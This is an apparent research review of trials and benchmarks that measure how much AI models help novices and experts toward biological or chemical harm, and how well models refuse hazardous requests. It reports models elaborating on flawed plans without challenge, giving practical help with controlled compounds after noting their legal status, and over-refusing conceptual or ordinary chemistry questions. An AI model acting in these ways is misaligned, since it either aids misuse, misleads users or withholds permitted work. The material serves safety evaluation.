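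Most people in the studies so far were novices. Anthropic has also run trials with trained biologists, who are better able to use what a model tells them. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes one in which biologists with doctoral-level training, but no background in biological weapons or defence, had up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders used a 96-point scale that included 18 critical points, and an error on any of these would make the whole procedure fail.

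| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of the model, without the usual refusals. The best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two participants' protocols had at least four.

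Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures would be a notable result. If each of the 18 points carries the same independent risk, someone who averages 4.3 failures would write a flawless protocol about 0.7% of the time ((1 − 4.3/18)¹⁸), and someone who averages 1.8 would do so about 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸). Participants would therefore reach Anthropic's benchmark well before most of their protocols worked.

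These results support only cautious conclusions, because the groups were small and biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those with the older Opus 4.5. However, the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours, while the Opus 4.6 group had three. As in Zhang and colleagues' study, the model alone did about as well as the people using it. The participants here had doctorates, so a lack of biology knowledge can't fully explain this.

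In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop plans for a biological catastrophe, and outside experts graded the plans. The graders didn't consider any plan both greatly improved by the model's help and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model would elaborate on a user's unworkable idea without challenging it. A model with this weakness may also explain a flawed document fluently without pointing out its flaws.

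Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to explore the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Several independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least. One expert warned that this might be partly an illusion, since people are worst at spotting mistakes in subjects they don't know. Researchers can't tell from users' ratings which explanation is right, but they can find out by using a comparison group and independent graders.

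### From trial results to threshold judgements

Anthropic uses these trials to judge its models against two thresholds. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. The "CB-2" threshold covers helping more capable users, such as teams that include experts, with novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

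In April 2026, Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether Mythos Preview reached the CB-1 threshold, but applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. It judged that the model did not reach CB-2. In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In July, Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

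In April Anthropic had already admitted that, on a very literal reading of the second threshold, Mythos Preview and many other models gave expert teams "significant help" simply by making them more productive. It said it would probably revise the text, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel weapons. In September Anthropic described CB-2 as "functionally replacing rare expert talent" and concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of it. There was a good case for the change, because a threshold that any useful assistant would cross is of little use, but it makes the judgements before and after August harder to compare.

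In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. Fable has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic again judged that the model had not reached CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Participants worked on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, and 27 of 32 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

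Fifteen working days is about 120 hours, so if the graders are right, the model made the participants more than seven times as fast. Estimates like these are weaker evidence than a comparison group, because people who have just relied on a tool for two days cannot easily judge how they would have managed without it. Working faster also doesn't mean that a team's plan is workable.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't cross the second threshold, but he objects to the method. He wants Anthropic to make clear what kind of higher score would have changed its decision. He also expects that some future model will overcome the current weaknesses all at once, and he is not convinced that these trials would catch that in advance.

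The criticism is partly fair. In April Anthropic did publish some numerical benchmarks beforehand. For example, it would have treated top ratings from at least a third of its specialists, with a minimum of three, as a sign of possible CB-2 capability. But crossing a benchmark would only have informed Anthropic's judgement, not decided the outcome. Amazon's fixed rule gives a clear verdict but depends on somewhat arbitrary numbers, such as the 10% minimum. Fixed rules are easier for outsiders to check, but with groups as small as Anthropic's, a strict statistical rule would miss all but very large effects, so relying on judgement may be more cautious.

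Anthropic also uses a more cautious baseline, measuring uplift against the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker. A comparison with the other models people can already use would show how much risk one more model adds in 2026. But if every developer made that comparison, each new model might look harmless beside the last one while the total help available kept growing.

### What a written plan can show

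A written plan is good evidence of what its author knows or can find out. Experts can spot missing steps, contradictions and errors that would ruin the work. If nearly every protocol in a trial has several fatal errors, the participants were not ready to begin, however good their practical skills.

A good plan is much weaker evidence of success, since its author may lack the tacit knowledge to carry it out. Anthropic makes the same point about its own trial, noting that even experts find the procedure difficult and that someone with a flawless protocol would still be far from completing it. Gupta and colleagues call their experts' estimates "projective" because nobody carried out the plans. They also cite an earlier randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, which found no significant uplift on its main measure.

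Written studies can also underestimate what people could do. Participants hand in their work after a day or two, while a real attempt could last for months. Someone working in a lab can notice that a step has failed, ask the model why and try again, so an error that would make a written plan fail may delay them by only a week.

### Documents and images

None of these studies compared a model that could read images with one that couldn't, so none isolates the effect of that ability. Zhang and colleagues come closest, because they used the VCT and LAB-Bench, which both contain questions with pictures, but they don't report results for those questions separately. Amazon, Anthropic and the UK institute graded written plans and protocols, though some of their participants may have shown a model a figure from a paper.

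Models raised novices' scores on the text-only human pathogens test by 31 percentage points, from 10.4% to 41.3%, so large gains don't require images. On the VCT, they raised novices' scores by 23 points. The tests cover different subjects, so comparing them can't show whether images made the models less helpful. The comparison does suggest that much of the help came from the models' knowledge of biology.

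One task in Zhang and colleagues' study, a long virology problem in six parts, bears more directly on documents because everyone who attempted it, with or without models, received the key scientific paper and two hours to study it. This was the only one of the eight sets on which models gave no clear benefit. Participants without models scored 58.2% and those with them 53.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed the hardest part, finding it, and left participants to interpret it.

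The assisted group did not keep its lead when everyone had the same document, which suggests that models helped most with something other than interpretation. But only about fifteen people did the task, some of the models refused to help, and the researchers accidentally left a required part out of the instructions. The models also date from mid-2025, and models have become a good deal better at reading images since then.

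## Trials in real laboratories

A good written protocol can still fail if its author makes a mistake carrying it out, such as picking up the wrong bottle. A few researchers have therefore given novices a real laboratory and recorded what they managed to do. By far the largest such trial, which Amazon's researchers cited, had 153 novices. The nonprofit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

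### Eight weeks at the bench

Most participants were undergraduates, half of them in the biological sciences, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, so blocked answers probably explain little of the result.

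The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the genetic material in a sample. The cell, DNA and virus tasks formed the core. Together, these three resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used low-risk materials and made sure the product of one task was not an ingredient of the next.

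Staff gave participants a goal and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocol. Participants had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone had four hours of training in language models beforehand, including image tools. The internet-only group could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked AI tools on its computers. The scientists who graded the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

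Unlike the written studies, this trial tests whether people can carry out the work successfully. It doesn't test whether they can obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which writers who stress physical constraints consider serious obstacles.

### Few people finished

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
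| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as their main measure. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three, as did four of the 77 people with models. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet-only group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. With two more successes, the model group would have had the higher rate.

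The researchers had planned for much higher success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. So the main result is decent evidence against a very large effect, but poor evidence that there was no effect.

The result still surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known.

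| | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success with models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions. The remaining 30 respondents were biosecurity experts, whose predictions fell between those of the other two groups. After 65 respondents learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most either lowered their estimate or kept it the same, but nine raised it.

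Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. They estimate that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would complete a task with the internet alone, about 28% would complete it with AI, with an interval of 15% to 52%. They estimate an 85.5% probability that AI provides any benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is more exploratory than the main comparison.

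The model group also got further. The researchers divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and at each step except the last one in assembling DNA, a larger share of the model group succeeded. These 21 results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so an early lead tends to persist. But an analysis of how far each person got also favoured the model group on every task, with probabilities of a real benefit between 81% and 96%.

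The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells. The model group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. However, the researchers did not correct for testing four tasks, and the difference would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

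Differences between participants also mattered a great deal. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing a virus, only about 2% of the internet-only group would have managed both (0.184 × 0.118). At least 6.6% did, so the same few capable people probably succeeded at several tasks. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning, a typical gap between participants, had 1.9 times the odds of success at growing cells. Access to models went with about 1.8 times the odds.

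### Photographs sent and videos watched

Every participant with access to a model could photograph a dish or an instrument and ask about it. About 60% of them uploaded at least one image during the eight weeks. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could not count images sent to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all model use.

Among people with models, those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Each additional standard deviation of images was associated with an odds ratio of 0.95 (interval 0.59 to 1.52). About 69% of the model group succeeded at this task. From that rate, an odds ratio of 0.95 corresponds to a 68% chance of success, and the ends of the interval correspond to 57% and 77%. Even taken at face value, the result is consistent with a fairly large benefit or harm.

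The relationship between sending photographs and success shouldn't be taken at face value, because nobody randomly assigned participants to send them. Participants chose whether to send photographs, for reasons that also affect success. If those with dying cells uploaded the most, photographs would look useless even if they saved many of the cells. For example, suppose that sending photographs raises anyone's chance of success by ten percentage points, but the people who send them would otherwise have done ten points worse than everyone else. The two effects would cancel, and the data would show no relationship.

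The bias could also run the other way. Diligent participants may have uploaded more photographs but would have done well without them, in which case the images helped even less than the odds ratio suggests. The count also includes images unrelated to growing cells, and it treats a blurred picture of the wrong dish the same as a sharp picture of the right one. Settling the question would require randomly assigning participants to two groups that use the same model and letting only one group upload images. METR (2026), a post by one of the trial's authors, also concludes that more data is needed to know whether uploading images helps.

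Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This ranking may slightly understate how helpful people found AI, because those who liked it could split their votes among several models. The model group also spent more time with models than on any one website. Even so, its members' belief that the models were helping them fell between weeks two and eight, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

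Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may teach some laboratory skills better than text does, such as keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A video shows a novice how to move their hands, whereas a model that reads images takes a picture from the novice and usually replies in words. Better image reading would help the model recognise unhealthy cells in a dish, but it wouldn't by itself show the novice how to handle the next dish.

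YouTube was popular, and participants who searched it more did somewhat better at growing cells (odds ratio 1.45), but neither fact proves that it helped. The interval of 0.96 to 2.18 includes no effect, and keen participants may simply have watched more videos.

### Wrong choices made before the bench

The model group did worse on only one task, assembling DNA, which researchers have since examined more closely than any other. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by researchers from SecureBio and RAND. They used the participants' notebooks and conversations with models to work out where people had gone wrong.

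Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list and a suitable way to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer by studying the data that came with the task. In the original analysis, 60 people in the model group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. But many of those 56 had requested several candidates, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis instead counted what each person used in their last attempt.

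| Stage | People remaining | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| In the model group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Chose correctly | 33 | 27 |
| Also had the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

Of the 65 people who did not succeed, 31 had made a wrong choice that manual skill could not fix. Another 17 never requested materials, and the other 17 failed although their choices would have worked. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. The model group submitted its first requests sooner than the internet-only group, but reached a correct request at a similar rate.

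Poor manual skill therefore can't explain the whole result. For many people, the failure began when the model did not correctly work out what the supplied data implied. A model that was better at interpreting data could have helped, but the data were text, so the finding is not evidence about images. The table also covers only the model group, so it doesn't show whether people with only the internet made the same mistakes more or less often.

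The reanalysis also estimates how hard the manual part was. Twelve of the 29 people who made the right choices succeeded, so the success rate at the bench "could be as high as 41%". Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the people who didn't make the right choices would have failed at the bench anyway. There are two reasons to think that 41% is too high for the group as a whole.

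The 29 were not a random sample of the 60. Choosing correctly required care, persistence or a good way of questioning the model, and people with those qualities may also have been better at lab work. The same people tended to succeed at several tasks, which is some reason to suspect this.

Counting only the last attempt may also inflate the figure. People stop once they succeed, so all twelve successes fall in the group that chose correctly. But someone who chose the right pieces, failed at the manual work and then switched to the wrong pieces would count as having chosen wrongly, and the calculation would leave out their manual failure. It isn't clear how many people did this, but each of them would make the manual work look easier than it was.

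If better advice could not have helped any of the 31 people with wrong choices to succeed, 12 of the 77 (16%) would still have finished. If all 31 had done as well as the 29, about 25 (32%) would have finished. The internet-only group's rate was 18%, so correct advice at this step might have made the models clearly useful for this task or made almost no difference. The 41% is also imprecise because it is based on only 29 people, and its 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 59%.

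Models have since improved at the same step. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and their advice is much more reliable when a novice words a question badly. The second improvement may matter as much as the first, because novices don't write like the experts who create test questions. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift.

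That seems likely for assembling DNA but less certain for the whole sequence, since a participant would still have to complete the other two core tasks. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the results of repeating the trial, the median prediction for the model group was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. The forecasters made these predictions before the reanalysis appeared.

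Repeating the trial is possible but slow. METR estimates that it cost $1.9 million, comparable to some written tests, and considers the shortage of skilled staff the main constraint. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. METR recommends running such trials about every six months and using them to check the cheaper tests developers run in between. Under this plan, a developer might have to strengthen the safeguards of a model already in use, which is impossible once its weights are public.

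### Los Alamos and the UK institute

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico used a more routine procedure. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein over three days. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. Anyone who failed could try a second time.

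On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it completed all three days. After two attempts, four people with the model and three without it had done so. Laboratory analysis then confirmed the protein in samples from three people with the model and two without it. In a group of five, each person accounts for twenty percentage points, so even the largest of these differences could easily be luck. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which probably made the two groups' results more alike. The researchers describe the study as a pilot and emphasize their observations more than the count.

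In early runs, volunteers used a multimodal version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none, which confused people who had never used the equipment. Volunteers also found the camera awkward to position and the model's spoken interruptions distracting, and they generally used written instructions instead. The researchers then switched to o1 with text, which seemed to solve these problems, although participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

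This is direct evidence that poor image reading can make a model's help worse, but it comes from a few volunteers using an early system. Romero-Severson and colleagues still expect vision, video and speech to be essential to a useful laboratory assistant. Their experience also points to a gap in tests that use clear photographs of common problems, since a model might diagnose a contaminated dish perfectly and still fail to recognize the user's machine.

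UK AISI has also studied how using models affects success at laboratory tasks, but has published few details. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes a line from the institute's trends report that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to a model. Without a comparison group's success rate, this doesn't show that the model helped. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the people without a model learned to grow cells, so novices' success with a model would not by itself have shown that the model helped them.

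The institute's laboratory work checked only some of the protocols that models had written, although Transformer reports that it tested the nearly fivefold advantage in writing protocols. The institute also found that models could retrieve the right DNA sequences from databases but struggled to put them together in the correct order. Many people in the Active Site trial failed at similar computer work, and the institute's finding suggests that the problem wasn't just novices asking bad questions.

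### How much of the skill is tacit?

Before these trials, people who doubted that AI would help novices cited the need for tacit knowledge, while people who worried that it would cited test scores. The Active Site trial did not fully support either argument. Models that had outscored virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test barely changed how many people finished, but the reanalysis traced many failures to incorrect written advice, which has little to do with hands-on skill.

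In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue against the idea that laboratory inexperience keeps people safe. They and their co-authors work at SecureBio, and Mak also worked on the reanalysis, so the paper and the reanalysis are not independent. They distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge. "Weak" tacit knowledge is judgment that experts could write down but usually haven't. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as being able to feel play in a bicycle hub. "Communal" knowledge is spread across a team.

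They consider it more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

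On this view, calling all five "tacit knowledge" makes the easy skills look as hard as the difficult ones. Jia and colleagues point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter a competition to engineer biological systems each year. They also argue that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error.

The degrees and competitions are weaker evidence than they look, because those students had teachers, working equipment and classmates. The Active Site trial is a better test. Without a teacher or AI, 55% of the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive through several generations. Hong and colleagues think this challenges the belief that such work has to be learned from a mentor, although they had assumed a rate of 53% when planning the trial. The results on the harder tasks give less support to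 Jia and colleagues. Most people did not complete those tasks in eight weeks, with or without a model, and 17 people failed at assembling DNA even with the right choices.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case for tacit knowledge also mainly concerns the lower half of the table and communal knowledge, rather than skills such as using a pipette. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but reply that some of it is unnecessary for a dangerous outcome and that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. Much of their argument depends on this claim, which outsiders can't easily check because publishing detailed evidence would itself be dangerous. The trials can't test it either, because their tasks were deliberately harmless and simplified.

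The virologists predicted the highest success rates, whereas they should have predicted low ones if people with laboratory experience habitually exaggerated how hard their work is for outsiders. There were only 17 virologists, so this may be chance, but they may also have forgotten what it was like to be a beginner and underestimated their own tacit knowledge.

Image reading matters most for the common failures in the middle of the table, because they often have visible signs and their fixes are already written down. A model can't practise a manual technique for someone, and it may be no better than a person at diagnosing an undocumented failure. But a novice who would need weeks or months to learn to recognise contamination could send it a photograph instead. The image tests in which models now outscore experts cover this kind of help. The laboratory trials haven't yet shown how much difference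 it makes, because none of them compared participants who could use image reading with participants who couldn't.

### Novices or experts

Another objection to these trials is that they test novices rather than people with training. Someone with training knows what to ask, recognises a bad answer and can already do the manual work. A better model should therefore help experts before it helps novices. If so, a developer who waits for novices to succeed in a trial will get the warning late. Some past attackers did have training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists, and the FBI concluded that an army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

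The usual reply is that there are far more novices. The added risk from a group depends on its size, on the share of its members who want to cause harm, and on how much a model raises their chance of success:

added risk = number of people × share with intent × increase in chance of success

A hypothetical country has 300 million people without advanced training in biology and 200,000 with it. If the same share of each group intends to cause harm, there are 1,500 times as many novices as experts with that intent. Raising the novices' chance of success by 0.01 percentage points would then add as much risk as raising the experts' chance by 15 percentage points. Experts may also gain less at any one step, because they could already do much of the work.

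This calculation leaves out how much harm each attack would do, and an expert's attack might do far more than a novice's. It also holds only if the novices' chance of success rises. If they still fail at an essential step, it doesn't matter how many of them there are. The reply therefore shows that novices are worth studying, but not that a trial with novices gives enough warning about everyone else.

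METR partly accepts the objection. It considers the novice trial informative about other kinds of user, since scores in different fields tend to rise together, but it wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now. These will be harder to run, partly because experts vary more than novices, from recent graduates to professors with twenty years at the bench. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing each expert's results on two similar tasks, one done with a model and one without, with half of the experts using the model first. Success is also harder to define when a team is trying something new, because there may be no established result to compare it with.

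The trained biologists in Anthropic's studies did no laboratory work, but ordinary science offers some evidence of how much AI helps such people there. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. This isn't a controlled comparison, and these researchers weren't trying to learn an unfamiliar procedure, but it suggests that physical work limits what experts gain from AI too.

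A model's ability to read images could affect experts and novices differently. An expert knows which dish to photograph and will usually notice when the model has misread it, but can often interpret the dish without help. A novice needs the interpretation more but is less able to ask for it or check it. Someone trained in a neighbouring field may know enough to take a useful photograph but still need help interpreting it. Neither the Active Site trial nor the Los Alamos pilot was designed to test such people.

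## Tests of whether models recognise the line and hold back

The Active Site trial ran its models without safety classifiers, so it measured how much the models could help. The public versions may help less, because they decline some requests. A model could in principle explain a document to anyone and refuse only when asked to help carry out something dangerous. If models did this reliably, better reading would add much less to the risk of misuse.

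Knowledge tests can't show whether models recognise hazardous requests and hold back. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a standard set of 408 multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry, and notes that the set doesn't assess whether a model would give hazardous assistance in a conversation. To measure restraint, researchers have to ask the model for such assistance and record what it does.

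### Naming the risk and answering anyway

DualChem tests whether models recognise the line and hold back in chemistry. The data company Scale AI built it with advice from US government experts, including a centre at the standards agency NIST. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions that could come from either a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm. A similar question about bicycles might be how to take off a front wheel in ten seconds, because a racer with a puncture and a thief would need the same answer.

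Scale AI tested more than 30 models, which averaged about 50%, with the best near 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one. With a model, they did about as well as the average model working alone and much worse than the best. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern among novices. Scale AI's announcement omits the number of participants, the model they used and whether the unaided group could search the web. If that group couldn't, the 16-point gain doesn't measure uplift over the usual baseline of internet access.

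Models often recognised that a question was dual use but usually still gave a substantive answer. Sehwag reports that spotting a risk was only weakly connected to refusing. Every question has a legitimate use, so answering after noting a risk is not necessarily a failure. For example, it is acceptable for a model to mention thieves and then explain the quick release.

More worryingly, Sehwag also found that when Scale AI had models rate the severity of scenarios that experts had labelled benign or harmful, the ratings agreed only weakly with the experts' judgements. A model that can't tell a slightly sensitive question from a very dangerous one has little basis for deciding which to refuse.

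*ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 models on 300 compounds. The 100 "risk-group" compounds came from records of controlled drugs, toxic chemicals and similar substances, and the 200 reference compounds had been inactive in toxicity assays. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to identify a compound and to give practical help with making, preparing or obtaining it. They labelled the responses by hand.

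| Response | Risk group | Reference compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned legal status when identifying the compound | 64.9% | 5.5% |
| Gave substantive practical help | 74.8% | 90.5% |
| Explicitly refused | 22.1% | 6.1% |

Models treated the two groups differently, but they still helped with three-quarters of the requests about risk-group compounds. They gave practical help about as often when they mentioned a compound's legal status (73.2% of cases) as when they didn't (77.8%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 17 points less help when they mentioned it to 8 points more.

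One reason may be that models can know a compound's legal status without mentioning it. Shao and colleagues asked eight models about four precursors, ingredients that the law controls because people can turn them into something else. The models mentioned precursor status in only 4 of 64 answers when asked generally to identify the compound, but in 44 of 64 when asked directly about that status. Some models that said nothing about legal status in the main audit may therefore have known it, which would blur the comparison. Their knowledge was often shallow, however, as only 7 of the 64 direct answers cited a regulatory framework that applied.

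Restraint also varied greatly between models that mentioned legal status about equally often. Gemini 3.5 Flash mentioned it for 81% of the risk-group compounds and Kimi K2.6 for 85%, but Gemini gave practical help in 10% of cases and Kimi in 96%. Developers apparently can't rely on a model's knowledge of the rules to make it hold back.

### Judging the action separately from the substance

Shao and colleagues propose using a system outside the model to decide whether to answer a request. One part of the system checks the compound against official lists and assesses its similarity to listed compounds and its predicted effects on the body. The other, a small language model, sorts the request into one of four classes, and questions about a single product, such as a bicycle degreaser, could fall into any of them.

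| Class | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What is this degreaser made of? | Allow for any compound |
| Protective | Should I wear gloves when I use it? | Allow for any compound |
| Transformative | How can I make my own? | Depends on the compound |
| Acquisition | Where can I get five litres? | Depends on the compound |

For the last two classes, the system blocks requests if it has flagged the compound, allows requests if the evidence is complete and raises no flag, and holds unclear cases for review.

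This design closely follows the distinction between helping someone understand a thing and helping them act on it. A descriptive answer explains what something is and how it works, while a transformative or acquisition answer helps the user make or get it. The system can therefore explain a very dangerous compound to a student without helping anyone produce it. US arms rules similarly control defense services separately from technical data.

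The match isn't exact, because whether help is actionable depends on who receives it, and the classifier's only input is the request. Troubleshooting questions are also hard to classify. "Why does my wheel drag?" sounds like a descriptive question, but the answer tells the person how to fix it. None of the four classes is specifically for such questions, which are the ones people are most likely to ask with a photograph attached.

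Shao and colleagues tested the system on 82 compounds that US law began to control after 2016 and on 410 reference compounds. They paired each compound with 64 fixed requests, half of which were operational (transformative or acquisition requests). For the controlled compounds, the system stopped 93.9% of operational requests and held the rest for review. It allowed 98.3% of all descriptive and protective requests, including every protective one.

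Their counts show why the system needs both parts. It flagged 77 of the 82 controlled compounds. Blocking every request about those 77 would also have blocked 77 × 32 = 2,464 requests for descriptions or safety advice. Blocking every operational request regardless of the compound would have blocked 410 × 32 = 13,120 requests about the reference compounds.

Even with both parts, the system stopped or held 25.1% of the operational requests about reference compounds. That would frustrate a chemist doing ordinary work. Most of these cases involved doubts about a compound's identity or source, which better records might resolve.

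The researchers tested the system on templates whose wording they had examined during development, and real requests are messier. All 269 descriptive requests that the system wrongly restricted came from two templates with operational vocabulary, one of which asked for an explanation of a form for approving sample purchases. The classifier therefore still reacted to words as well as meaning. Checking compounds against a list can also miss those that aren't on it, and the researchers found that screening by similarity worked less well for drugs with an unfamiliar basic structure.

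A review of AI in chemistry, *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), argues for a similar "separation between capability and permission" in automated laboratories. A model could propose a step, but independent controls would determine whether the equipment carries it out. Shao and colleagues also aim mainly to control connected tools, and they tested their system with simulated tool calls. If someone reads an answer and does the work by hand, there is no tool call to block, so a developer would have to apply the same permission check to the answer itself.

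### The boundary between concepts and practice

The most detailed public test of refusals covers biology. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 prompts that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote for SecureBio. The prompts fall into three sets, one of which keeps the DURC label that US policy has since dropped.

| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety researchers |
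| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues gave 52 models each prompt ten times. Three other models judged whether each response contained the specific thing the user had asked for. A response that gave only general background when the user had asked for a procedure counted as a refusal, so a model that explained freely but withheld practical help would score well.

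Models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 prompts that they should not answer for the general public. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate, and several other Claude models exceeded 90%. In a later assessment, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones.

Models that are strict about biology aren't necessarily strict about chemistry. In Shao and colleagues' audit, Claude models gave practical help with 94% to 100% of the risk-group compounds. The larger collection behind that audit consists mostly of pharmaceuticals and psychoactive drugs, whereas Anthropic's thresholds concern weapons with catastrophic potential, so the company's strongest safeguards may not have been meant for most of these compounds.

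BioTIER's scores also don't measure how dangerous an answer was. A wrong answer counts the same as a correct one, so Marshall and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on access to information. *SciHazard* (2026), a paper on another benchmark of scientific risks, argues that automated graders without specialist knowledge tend to judge by superficial features of the text.

Marshall and colleagues compared each model's pattern of refusals across all the prompts to see whether models differ in what they refuse as well as how often. The overall tendency to refuse accounted for 61% of the variation between models. Another 10% was related to how practical or conceptual the prompts were. Anthropic's models were more likely than recent models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. This is only a tendency, because 10% is a modest share and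 software rated how practical each prompt was.

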